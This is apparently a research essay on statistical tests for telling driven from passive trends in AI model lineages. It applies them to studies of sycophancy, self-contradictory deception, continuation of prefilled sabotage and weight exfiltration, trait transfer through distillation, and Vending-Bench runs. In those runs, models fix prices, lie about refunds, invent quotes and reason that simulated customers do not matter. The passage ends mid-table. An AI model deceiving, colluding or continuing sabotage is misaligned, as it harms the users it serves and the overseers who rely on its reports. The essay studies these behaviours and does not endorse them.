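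To test the method, the researchers took 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs, and trained a classifier on four-fifths of them. On the rest, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one with probability 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.79 for PhyloLM. But each test used only about 33 pairs, and telling a fine-tune's parent from a random model is much easier than telling it from a sibling. Some of the apparent errors were pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, which Wu and colleagues count as undocumented relatives. Others were pairs of a small Qwen3 derivative and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which less plausibly share an ancestor.

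The branch lengths are not a reliable measure of how much a model has changed. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on ten maths examples, its DNA moved by 0.69. When they used 10,000 examples, it moved by only 0.80. Their suggestion that Qwen and Gemma evolve faster than Llama is therefore weak, because it is based on branch lengths.

Neither tree shows which of two models came first. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples, and Ogawa and colleagues use this effect to recover the direction. A child inherits the increase from its parent and gains another from its own fine-tuning. On 25 small trees, the method identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing in most of the trees. But it assumes that the investigator knows the root and the possible training tasks, has every model in the tree, and can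 obtain exact probabilities.

Grouping models by their behaviour can also be circular. If researchers group models by how similarly they write, and then find that neighbours are similarly sycophantic, the grouping may have produced part of the result. Researchers can avoid this by using release records and weights to group the models instead.

### Why 40 fine-tunes are close to one observation

Members of a family tree are not independent data points, even when the tree is known perfectly. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed this out in 1985, when his colleagues routinely treated species as independent. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) gives the example of two ancestors with 100 identical daughter species each, where the sample size is two rather than 200.

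Fine-tunes are not identical, but the loss can be almost as large. Suppose that sycophancy rates vary between base models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that fine-tuning adds an unrelated change with a standard deviation of 3. The mean of 40 fine-tunes of one base has a variance of

10² + 3²/40 ≈ 100.2,

compared with 10² + 3² = 109 for a single fine-tune. As evidence about models in general, the 40 are worth 109/100.2, or about 1.1, independent models. Had they come from 40 unrelated bases, the variance of their mean would have been only 2.7.

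Shared ancestry affects steps (each child's score minus its parent's) less than it affects scores, because subtracting the parent's score removes what the children inherited. But the steps from one parent all depend on the same measurement of that parent. If a parent has 40 children and chance made its measured score 2 points too low, all 40 steps will be 2 points too high.

Felsenstein's remedy, independent contrasts, replaces scores with differences between relatives. Suppose two fine-tunes of one base model score 10 and 14 for sycophancy, and two fine-tunes of another score 30 and 32. The contrasts are 4 and 2 within the families, and 19 between the family averages of 12 and 31. These three differences arose on separate parts of the tree. To make them comparable, a researcher divides each by its expected standard deviation, which grows with the square root of the time or training that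 separates the models. To test whether sycophancy rises with model size, for example, the researcher calculates the same contrasts for size and checks whether the two sets are correlated.

Researchers could use an AI model's weights to estimate how much training it has had. In one Pythia model, the square of Ritch's distance closely tracked the cumulative learning rate, a measure of the amount of training (*R*² = 0.98). This works only until the distance reaches its maximum.

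The difference between two sibling models' scores cannot show a trend by itself, because a push that raises both scores by 5 points leaves the difference unchanged. One solution is to compare differences in score with differences in release date. A simpler one is to average all the steps from one parent and count the average as a single step.

### Traits that pass between families

Independent contrasts assume that traits pass only from parent to child. Merging breaks that assumption because a merged model belongs to two branches at once. Shared data and distillation can also break it without leaving any record.

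Ritch scored how well the distances between models fit a tree, with 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for the worst. Within single lineages, distances in weights scored 0.03 and distances in outputs scored 0.27. Across lineages, weights scored 0.27 and outputs 0.36. Outputs therefore fit a tree less well than weights do, and they are closer to the behaviour that alignment researchers want to track.

Distillation can pass on traits that nobody put into the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls or broadly misaligned behaviour, and had it write only sequences of numbers. Student models trained on these numbers could pick up the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set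 of added weights. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that transfer also occurs between model families, though less cleanly. They also trained their students with LoRA, so it may explain their result too.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, ran an experiment closer to what developers do, using ordinary science and reasoning questions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people when this helped it meet a business goal, and another to avoid such risks. The first copy avoided harm in 25 per cent of test scenarios and the second in 56 per cent. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers trained students from other base models on the correct answers only. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 28 per cent of scenarios after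 learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 52 per cent after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 31 and 59 per cent.

The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and Granite showed almost no difference with them. Refusal of harmful requests did not shift consistently with either kind of teacher. With the Qwen teachers, a smaller difference in harm avoidance appeared even when the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment can also pass to students in this way.

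Sideways transfer can make a single event look like a pressure acting on many model families. If a popular model became more sycophantic and ten developers trained their next models on its answers, sycophancy could rise in ten families at once. Researchers comparing models with their successors would count ten rises, all with the same cause. They could count them as one if they knew about the shared source, but developers do not always disclose whose outputs they used.

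## The minimum test: whether the least affected models also change

A researcher can use the minimum test without knowing which models descend from which. Gregory illustrates it with two computer simulations that McShea published in 1994, one of a passive trend and one of a driven trend. The mean rose in both. In the passive simulation, the lowest value stayed at or near the lower bound, where it had begun, while in the driven one the whole group moved up, away from the bound.

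Gregory treats a rising minimum as strong but not conclusive evidence of a driven trend, and an unchanged minimum as only a hint of a passive one. Some trends are driven within part of a group without changing the group's minimum. Driven trends in opposite directions can also look passive when combined. If one developer's models become steadily more deceptive and another's steadily less so, the group as a whole spreads out as it would in a passive trend, although the trend in each family is driven.

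### The procedure

The researcher scores every model with the same test and the same judge, then groups the models by release date into periods of, say, half a year. For each period, the researcher calculates the mean, the median and a measure of the lowest scores. If the lowest scores rise about as much as the mean, the trend is more likely driven than passive. If the mean rises but the lowest scores stay at the bottom of the scale, the trend may be passive, or it may be driven by a push too weak or too recent to show.

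The lowest score, the obvious measure of the bottom, depends on how many models there are. The lowest of 10 values drawn from a bell curve is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below. So if developers release 10 models in one period and 100 in the next, the minimum drops on average by one standard deviation even if the distribution of scores stays the same.

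Chance errors in measurement also lower the measured minimum. Suppose 50 models each have a true deception rate of 5 per cent, and a researcher tests each one 100 times. The lowest measured rate will be 0 or 1 per cent about 85 per cent of the time. A single faulty result can also set the minimum. For example, a model that refuses every request will score zero for deception.

A low quantile is safer than the minimum because one odd model hardly changes it and it does not keep falling as the sample grows. The 10th percentile, for example, is the score that a tenth of the models fall below, roughly the fifth-lowest in a group of 50.

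But a low quantile can rise above the floor without any push. In the fair walk beside a wall, the 10th percentile is about 1.3 after 100 steps and the median is about 6.7. If the coin comes up heads six times in ten, these values are about 11 and 22. The ratio of the 10th percentile to the median is more informative than either value alone. In the fair walk, it stays at about a fifth because both values grow with the square root of the number of steps. With the loaded coin, it is about a half after 100 steps and keeps rising towards one.

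### How long a push takes to reach the bottom

Suppose that 50 lineages start on the floor, and call the bias per step *b* and the standard deviation of a single step σ. After *n* steps, the lineages are on average about *bn* above the floor, with a standard deviation of about σ√*n*. The lowest of 50 values from a bell curve lies on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, so it should clear the floor when *bn* equals 2.25σ√*n*, which gives

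*n* = (2.25σ/*b*)².

If each lineage moves up one unit 60 per cent of the time and down one unit otherwise, *b* is 0.2, σ is 0.98 and *n* is about 120. Other strengths of push give very different answers:

| Share of steps that go up | Bias per step | Steps until the lowest of 50 should clear the floor |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% | 0.1 | 500 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 120 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 27 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 9 |

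The formula is slightly pessimistic because it ignores the lift a lineage gets each time it meets the floor. With that lift included, and 60 per cent of steps going up, the last of the 50 lineages leaves the floor for good after about 100 steps on average. The chance of finding at least one lineage on the floor at a given moment falls sooner:

| Steps taken | No bias | 60% of steps go up |
|---:|---:|---:|
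| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 45% |
| 100 | 98% | 9% |

A line of AI models with eleven releases has taken only ten steps. After so few steps, the minimum will almost certainly be on the floor with or without a moderate upward push, so finding it there is not evidence for or against one. But if 80 per cent of steps went up, the minimum should rise above the floor within about ten releases, so a minimum that stays on the floor is evidence against a push that strong.

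Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting the lineages on the floor than by checking whether any are left there. After 24 steps, an average of 8 of the 50 lineages are on the floor if there is no bias, and 2 if 60 per cent of steps go up. Finding five or more there is good evidence against an upward bias of this size, because it happens 92 per cent of the time when there is no bias and 6 per cent of the time when there is. These figures assume that every lineage began on the floor and that the researcher knows the usual size of a step. Neither is known for AI models, so the count is weaker evidence for them than the example suggests.

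### Sycophancy in 102 models

Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models from 17 companies by release date. Each model received the same 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions, from users leaning in opposite directions. The score is again the share of arguments that support the user's leaning.

Because of this pairing, a score above 50 per cent is a sign of sycophancy rather than of one option being better. Suppose a model always gives three arguments for investing and one for saving. Its supporting share is 75 per cent when the user leans towards investing and 25 per cent when the user leans towards saving, so the average is 50 per cent.

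All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The first few released were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. The estimated slope is −0.24 percentage points a year, with a *p*-value of 0.766. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least that far from zero about 77 per cent of the time. Ratings of how much the models flattered and agreed with users show no significant trend either.

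The absence of a significant trend is informative because the estimate is fairly precise. The slope and *p*-value imply a standard error of about 0.8 points and a 95 per cent interval from −1.8 to +1.4 points a year, which the paper does not state. Even at the top of that range, the average would have risen by less than 4 points between the start of 2024 and September 2026. By comparison, when the researchers instructed their own chatbot to be more supportive, the supporting share in its conversations rose from 62 to 77 per cent.

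These results count against a strong, general push towards this kind of sycophancy since 2024. A ceiling cannot have kept the scores from rising, because the chatbot with the more supportive instructions scored above every model in the comparison. The flat average also fits the finding that participants did not prefer the more sycophantic version. But since the average did not rise, the data cannot show whether sycophancy tends to spread passively or is driven. They also do not rule out opposing pushes of similar strength.

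The models clearly share a tilt towards the user. If each company's models were equally likely to lean towards the user or away, the chance of all 17 companies' models leaning towards the user would be about 1 in 131,000. But a lowest score above neutral does not by itself show a driven trend, which is a change in scores, because the tilt could have been there from the start. Suppose that the earliest models already averaged 60 per cent, and that their successors varied around that figure with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of 102 models would then be expected to score about 52.5 per cent, so all of them could easily be above neutral with no bias per step.

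The lower scores of the first few models are harder to interpret. If no recent model scores as low as they did, the bottom of the group has risen. But there were few of them, and the scoring method could have produced the difference. In 26.9 per cent of cases the rater found no arguments on either side, which Conlon and Schwardmann recorded as 50 per cent. If a model's arguments support the user 65 per cent of the time, it scores 62 when a fifth of its replies contain no arguments and 57.5 when half contain none. Early models that gave vaguer answers would therefore look less sycophantic than they were. Comparing the share of replies without arguments across release years would show whether this happened.

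The rater changed as well. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the earlier additions to the sample, but Anthropic withdrew it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the models added after April 2026. If Sonnet 4.5 finds fewer supporting arguments than Sonnet 4 in the same text, a real increase among the newest models could have gone unnoticed. Having Sonnet 4.5 rate some of the older replies again would show whether the two raters differ.

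The published slope describes the average model, but the minimum test requires a slope for the lowest-scoring models. About three-quarters of the models scored below the researchers' own baseline chatbot, whose first replies had a supporting share of about 64 per cent. Most of the group therefore lies between 50 and 64 per cent. That range combines all release dates, so it does not show whether the lowest scores have changed over time. The average could stay flat while the lowest scores fell, if higher scores rose. A researcher with the individual scores could check this by using quantile regression to fit a trend line to the 10th percentile instead of the mean.

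### When scores fall towards the floor

When a behaviour's rate changes at random, with no bias up or down except that it cannot go below a floor, its expected change is never negative. The mean of a large group of models can then rise or stay the same, but not fall. If the mean keeps falling towards zero, there must be another cause, such as a downward bias, a nearby ceiling, sorting among model families or a change in what the test measures.

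A ceiling has the opposite effect to a floor. Models that start near 100 per cent have more room to fall than to rise, so their average falls as they spread out. The same can happen with steps on the logit scale, which has no hard limit. A model at 90 per cent that is equally likely to move up or down by one logit ends at about 96 or 77 per cent, an average of 86. From 42 per cent, the same steps lead to about 66 or 21 per cent, an average of almost 44. Unbiased steps on the logit scale lower the mean rate only if models start above 50 per cent.

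Gregory notes that the minimum test reverses for falling trends, so the researcher follows the highest-scoring models instead of the lowest. If these worst models improve along with the average, the trend is more likely to be driven than passive.

An experiment in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows a falling trend. The researchers used 500 synthetic records of AI agents doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights out of a secure system. They cut each record off partway through the misconduct and presented it to a model as the model's own earlier work, a technique called prefilling. The model then wrote the next message, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether that message continued the misconduct.

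Newer models continued the misconduct much less often. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, did so in about 42 per cent of cases, compared with about 8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6 per cent for GPT-5.2. Wang and colleagues found that release date predicted the result better than model size did, at least for models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In one of their examples, Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, which avoided misconduct in about 76 per cent of cases. They suggest that Haiku's more recent safety training is the likely reason. The example is good evidence that size is not decisive, since chance error with 500 records is only about 2 points. It is weaker evidence that date matters, because Anthropic released the two models about two weeks apart.

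Passive spread from a floor cannot explain the fall. A nearby ceiling is also an unlikely explanation, because Claude 3 Haiku was at 42 per cent. Sorting among companies could lower an industry average, but it could not produce the drop from Claude 3 Haiku to Haiku 4.5, because both belong to the same line of models. That leaves a real push towards better behaviour, or a difference in how old and new models respond to the test.

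Wang and colleagues consider that a newer model might avoid the misconduct because it recognises that someone else wrote the earlier messages or that it is being tested. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards whether it had written those messages, it said no for 88 per cent of the records. They could not check how often it would wrongly deny writing messages that contained its own misconduct, because they had no genuine examples to show it.

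Their other experiments suggest that recognising inserted text is not the whole explanation. In one, they inserted answers that went against a model's usual preference on harmless questions, such as whether to choose indie games or blockbusters. Across eight models, the ability to detect inserted text was almost unrelated to the tendency to resist it (a correlation of 0.08). In another, they used questions about ethics and power-seeking. Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted reasoning in 86.8 per cent of cases, up from 48.7 on harmless questions, while its accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67.2 per cent to 52.7, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A model can therefore reject objectionable text without showing any sign of knowing that someone else wrote it.

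This makes a real improvement more plausible, but newer models may still recognise the whole situation as a test. A model that avoids misconduct also does not necessarily report it. Opus 4.5 acknowledged the earlier wrongdoing in about 48 per cent of cases, the highest rate of any model, and most models did so in fewer than 10 per cent.

On the reversed test, the highest rate appears to have fallen along with the average, as we would expect from a general push. Claude 3 Haiku continued the misconduct in 42 per cent of cases, while Sonnet 4.5, the worst of the three newer models named here, did so in 24 per cent. Four models are far too few to establish this, however.

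### How the bottom can rise without a push

Retiring old models can raise the minimum even if no line of models changes. Suppose that the models in use deceive in 0, 1, 2, 6 and 8 per cent of tests, and their developers withdraw the two oldest, which happen to be the two lowest. The minimum rises from 0 to 2 per cent and the mean from 3.4 to 5.3. In Gregory's biological version, simple groups die out, the new groups happen to be more complex, and the minimum rises although complexity has not increased within any lineage. This is a case of sorting, and scores and dates alone are not enough to distinguish it from a push.

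The remedy is to record every model under its release date and keep it in the data after it is withdrawn. That is easy if researchers tested the model when it was new. If they devise a test later, they can run it only on models that are still available. Conlon and Schwardmann queried models through the companies' services, so their sample could not include closed models that had already been withdrawn. Such gaps can bias the result in either direction. If the missing early models had low scores, the early minimum looks too high and a real rise may go unnoticed. If they had high scores, the early mean looks too low and its rise too steep.

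Sampling only flagship models causes a similar problem. Developers usually sell models in several sizes, and the gap between sizes can be large, such as the 16 points between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Small models might deceive in 5 per cent of tests and large ones in 20 per cent, in both 2024 and 2026. A researcher who tested both sizes in 2024 but only large models in 2026 would then see the minimum rise from 5 to 20 per cent. Comparing models of the same size across years removes this false rise.

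A stricter judge is harder to spot because it can raise every score at once. The mean and the minimum then rise together, as they would under a general push. Researchers can rule this out by having the new judge rescore old transcripts.

Even a real rise in the lowest scores may be a single event rather than a continuing push. For example, training on the answers of one sycophantic system could make the lowest scores jump once and then stop rising. A researcher who compared only the periods before and after the jump could not tell it from a continuing push. Several later releases from each line would show whether successors kept moving in the same direction.

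## The ancestor–descendant test: whether successors usually score higher

The ancestor–descendant test compares each model with its successor in the same line. If something pushes scores up in most lines, most successors should score higher than the models they replaced, whereas unbiased change should produce about as many falls as rises.

### The procedure

The researcher pairs each model with its direct successor and scores both with the same test and the same judge. After dropping ties and pairs that start near the floor, the researcher counts the rises and falls among the rest and compares them with an even split. Statisticians call this comparison a sign test, because it uses only the sign of each step. When rises and falls are equally likely, the number of rises behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The probability of exactly *k* rises in *n* pairs is then

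*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) × (1/2)ⁿ.

If scores are equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of five rises in five pairs is 1/32. The two-sided *p*-value also counts five falls, so it is 2/32, or 0.06. Six rises in six pairs give 0.03, so six is the smallest number of pairs that can reach the customary threshold of 0.05, and only if all six change in the same direction. With ten pairs, at least nine have to change in the same direction, because eight give 0.11.

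Small samples also miss real pushes. If 70 per cent of successors score higher in the long run, ten pairs will include nine or more rises only about 15 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a push that strong requires about 50 pairs, or about 200 if only 60 per cent of successors score higher.

Counting signs makes the choice of scale irrelevant, because a step that is a rise in percentage points is also a rise in logits. The average of a set of steps, however, can be negative in percentage points and positive in logits. The drawback of counting signs is that it ignores how large the steps are. Nine small rises and one very large fall would count as strong evidence of an upward bias, even if the average model ended up better behaved.

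### Which pairs to leave out

A model on the floor can only stay there or rise, so pairs that begin there make unbiased change look biased. In the walk beside a wall, if 50 walkers start on the floor and each takes ten steps decided by a fair coin, about 62 per cent of the 500 steps go up. A sign test on all 500 steps would give a *p*-value far below 0.001.

In that walk every step is one unit long, so leaving out the steps that start at zero is enough to restore an even split. Real steps vary in size, so a pair is suitable for the test only if the older model's score is further from the floor than a typical step. Otherwise the floor could cut short a fall of ordinary size. Pairs have to be selected on the older model's score alone. If a researcher also dropped pairs in which the newer model scored near the floor, a fall from 15 per cent to 1 would be excluded but a rise from 15 to 29 would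 be kept, biasing the remaining pairs towards rises.

Choosing pairs by the older model's score creates a smaller bias in the opposite direction, through regression to the mean. Scores include chance error, and models with unusually high scores tend to have had positive errors. Their successors get a fresh error, which is as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose that true deception rates average 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that chance error has a standard deviation of 4 points, roughly what a test with 50 trials would give. A model that scores 20 per cent then has an expected true rate of about 16, and an identical successor would score below 20 nearly four times in five. Anyone who picks the most deceptive models of one year and retests their successors will therefore probably find an improvement, even if the developers did nothing to reduce deception.

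One remedy is to split the test, using half of the scenarios to decide which pairs qualify and the other half to measure the step. This removes the bias caused by chance error, but not the effect of real recoveries. A developer whose model attracts complaints about flattery will usually try to fix the next one, so the flattery score may really fall after an unusually bad release. That fall is evidence of how developers respond to bad releases, but only weak evidence of whether models tend to score lower than their predecessors after ordinary releases.

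Chance error also makes neighbouring steps depend on each other. In a series of three models, the middle one is both a successor and a predecessor, so if its measured score is too high, the series shows a rise followed by a fall. If the three models are identical and only chance separates their scores, the series will contain one rise and one fall two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for two independent coin tosses.

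### Sycophancy in three generations of Gemini

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, has the best published series for sycophancy. Keough put 350 prompts to eight models from three generations and collected 8,830 responses between October 2025 and January 2026. The prompts fall into seven types, including faulty logic, claims of authority and demands for praise. A Gemini model scored each response for sycophancy from 1 (neutral or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic endorsement). In one prompt, the user claims to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and wants to hear that it is a breakthrough. A response that called the user a visionary scored 5.

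Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: with no added instructions, with a short instruction to put truth above agreement, and with a long procedure for checking the user's claims. The table gives mean scores over all three conditions, except in the last row. The Flash-Lite figures are not in the paper and were calculated from the other means.

| Models | Generation 2.0 | Generation 2.5 | Generation 3.0 |
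|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flash-Lite | about 1.4 | about 1.8 | none tested |
| Flash | 1.43 | 1.71 | 1.53 |
| Pro | none tested | 1.94 | 1.42 |
| All models | 1.43 | 1.83 | 1.48 |
| All models, no added instructions | 1.90 | 2.64 | 2.01 |

The generation averages contain one rise and one fall, but they mix models of different sizes, since the 2.0 generation had no Pro model and the audit includes no 3.0 Flash-Lite. Matching by size gives two rises and two falls. The 3.0 Pro figure is for Pro Preview, but a second version, Pro Low, scored 1.50, which is also a fall from 1.94. Both rises happened between generations 2.0 and 2.5 and both falls between 2.5 and 3.0. The models in each generation therefore probably changed for shared reasons, so it is safer to count them as one rise and one fall.

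Of all responses, 68 per cent scored exactly 1, the floor of the scale, so scores may have had little room to fall. Both sets of instructions push models towards 1, and the average with the short set was only 1.16. The last row, without added instructions, is therefore a better guide. There the 2.0 generation was 0.90 points above the floor and the step up was 0.74. A fall of the same size would also have fitted on the scale, so the pair narrowly qualifies.

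The two steps are unlikely to be due to sampling error. Keough's confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow because the same prompts recur across models and conditions, so the 8,830 responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. But when Keough compared the generations prompt by prompt, the differences remained far larger than chance would produce. The main uncertainty is that there are only two steps, and they went in opposite directions.

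Over the same releases, ability in this family kept rising, but whatever raised it did not also raise sycophancy. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 62.1 to 91.9 per cent, while the sycophancy score went from 1.43 to 1.42.

Keough is the study's only author, and the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight models tested. Favouritism does not seem to explain the pattern, however, as the judge gave itself the lowest score. DeepSeek V3, a model from another developer, scored a sample of the same responses about half a point lower, and the gap was almost the same for all three generations (0.56, 0.50 and 0.51 points). Changing the judge would therefore shift every generation's score by a similar amount without changing the direction of the differences between generations. A remaining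 worry is that the software could switch to a different Gemini judge when it ran out of quota, and it kept no record of any switch.

The human check is weak. Five people, including Keough and three members of Keough's family, rated 73 responses. They agreed poorly about how sycophantic a response was, and their average ratings correlated at only 0.23 with the judge's scores. Most of the prompts also came from a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rather than real users.

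### Deception in two studies with few direct successors

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception in 16 models that had no instruction or apparent reason to deceive. In their logic puzzle, the model reads a shuffled list of facts about who can contact whom, such as that Lucy can contact Brenda and Brenda can contact Brandon, and has to work out whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. In some puzzles one link is missing, so the right answer is no. The researchers then ask, in the same conversation, about a shorter stretch of the chain that contains the gap. If the model says yes to the long question but no to the short one, they count this as deceptive behaviour, reasoning that the model knew about the gap and contradicted itself.

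Each model answered 1,000 questions of each type at each of seven lengths, from 3 to 80 people. Because some models tend to answer "yes" regardless of the question, each model also answered every question in reverse (whether one person *cannot* contact another). The score is the geometric mean of the two contradiction rates.

A model that can follow a short chain but not a long one will contradict itself in the same way without intending to mislead. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the contradiction score can't be used to separate deception from guessing, so they add a second score that measures a consistent tendency to invent links or to deny them. The two scores rose together in most models. That makes random guessing less likely, but a model that answers that a link exists whenever it can't follow the chain would also score high on both. A fall in these scores from one release to the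 next may therefore reflect better reasoning as much as greater honesty.

Updates did not consistently raise or lower scores. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored lower than Qwen2.5, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-4o with all chain lengths combined. On chains of ten people alone, GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-4o (0.269 against 0.280), a difference well within chance error. At that length, GPT-4.1 mini scored clearly higher than GPT-4o mini (0.617 against 0.470).

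OpenAI's o3-mini and its successor o4-mini both scored 0.000 on chains of ten, so this tied pair has to be excluded from the comparison. The zero for o3-mini is partly due to the formula, a geometric mean, which is zero whenever either rate is zero. The model never contradicted itself on the direct questions but did so on 10.4 per cent of the reversed ones. For o4-mini, the reversed rate was 0.1 per cent. An ordinary average would have fallen from 5.2 per cent to almost zero.

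Longer chains can raise the scores of such pairs above the floor of zero. Strong models began to contradict themselves at around 20 people, and weak ones at around five. A researcher can lengthen the chain until the older model scores well above zero, then give both models the same version. The researcher has to fix the length before anyone looks at the newer model's score.

The second study, *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gave the models more reason to deceive. Each of 11 models played a consultant completing 14 connected tasks for a start-up, while another model played the supervisor. Unexpected events put the consultant under pressure. In one, investors threatened to withdraw $500,000 unless a report was ready in two weeks. After each project, a third model read the record and marked every exchange in which the consultant fabricated, concealed or dodged something. Every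 model went through 20 projects with the same sequence of events.

The eleven models included only one clear ancestor–descendant pair. DeepSeek V3-0324 deceived its supervisor in 79.3 per cent of exchanges, the highest rate in the study, and its successor V3.1 did so in 33.5 per cent. The standard errors are 2.3 and 3.6 points, so the fall is more than ten times its standard error and regression to the mean can explain very little of it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-0528, released between the two, scored 65.2 per cent, so there would still be a fall if R1-0528 were treated as the parent of V3.1.

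The two studies together supply four usable pairs:

| Older and newer model | What the score counts | Older | Newer | Direction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Contradictions, all lengths | graph only | graph only | Rise |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini | Contradictions, ten people | 0.470 | 0.617 | Rise |
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | Contradictions, all lengths | graph only | graph only | Fall |
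| DeepSeek V3-0324, V3.1 | Deceptive exchanges | 0.793 | 0.335 | Fall |

The four pairs split evenly, with two rises and two falls. Using the ten-person result for GPT-4.1 would change this to one rise and three falls, with a *p*-value of 0.63. OpenAI's two pairs may also share a cause, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have the same release date. Counting those pairs as one event leaves one rise and two falls.

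Comparing models with their successors can show a different trend from plotting scores by release date. Wu and colleagues found that scores tended to fall with later release dates across all 16 models in the puzzle study. A newcomer with a low score pulls the average down even if no existing line has improved. The ancestor–descendant test leaves out newcomers because they have no predecessor to compare them with.

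### Price-fixing and power-seeking in simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, has published striking claims about power-seeking in successive models. Its main test, Vending-Bench, gives a model $500, a vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

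Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a partial step back from Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices, and it told a supplier about a cheaper offer that did not exist. In business simulations other than Vending-Bench, which the company uses internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

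The difference looks large, but it comes from only 24 runs, and cartels formed in 13 of them. If cartels were unrelated to which model was playing, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur by chance about 10 per cent of the time (the two-sided *p*-value from Fisher's exact test, applied here to the published counts). If the true rates are one in three and three in four, a study would need about 25 runs of each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

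Other evidence from the same company supports the same conclusion. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to its competitors as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate prices was also more than twice as high. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

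Fable 5's score may have been higher in this case because it recognised the test. It wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. A model that treats a business simulation as a game may behave worse than it would towards real customers.

Even with more runs, this comparison would not strictly be an ancestor–descendant step, because Fable 5 belongs to a separate line and the successors of Opus 4.8 are Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The reports on the Opus line give few counts but describe what each model did. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the earlier models, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* summarises Andon Labs' findings on Opus 5, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers Opus 5.5.

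| Model | Price-fixing | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Yes | Lied about paying refunds |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Opus 5 | Proposed or joined schemes | Invented competitors' quotes |
| Opus 5.5 | None | Invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms |

Price-fixing fell from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 and again from Opus 5 to 5.5. The direction of change from 4.8 to 5 is unclear, because both models colluded and the reports contain no comparable counts. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, but no figure exists for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also did worse than Opus 4.8 on deception, but the test excludes this rise because the company had found no deception in Opus 4.8, so its score was already at the minimum and could not have fallen.

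The evidence for the two falls is also weaker than it looks. A cartel needs at least two willing members, and the three models in the Opus 5.5 games all refrained from collusion. Opus 4.8 would have appeared just as innocent in the five Arena runs if Fable 5 had not invited it to collude. Some of Opus 4.8's good conduct may also have come from a lack of skill, since it lost roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices about twice as high. Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it seemed to do so more out of fear of the consequences than on principle.

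Running the same simulation with fixed opponents, some of them always ready to collude, would test every Opus model under the same conditions. The company could then publish the number of runs with a cartel for each release, which would give several valid ancestor–descendant comparisons within the Opus line.

### Harmful answers in four families

A study of a related harm illustrates the danger of starting near the floor. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested how often models that accept both text and images could be tricked into giving harmful answers. Twenty-six specialists wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, half of them with an image. Human annotators rated the harmfulness of responses from four models, and later from four newer models by the same developers, producing 82,256 ratings in all. The attack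 success rate is the share of prompts that drew any harmful content.

Ford and colleagues report that the rate rose in the GPT and Claude families and fell in the Qwen family and Mistral's Pixtral family. But the changes they state do not match the rates they quote. The table averages their rates for prompts with and without images.

| Older and newer model | Older rate | Newer rate | Difference in points | Stated change |
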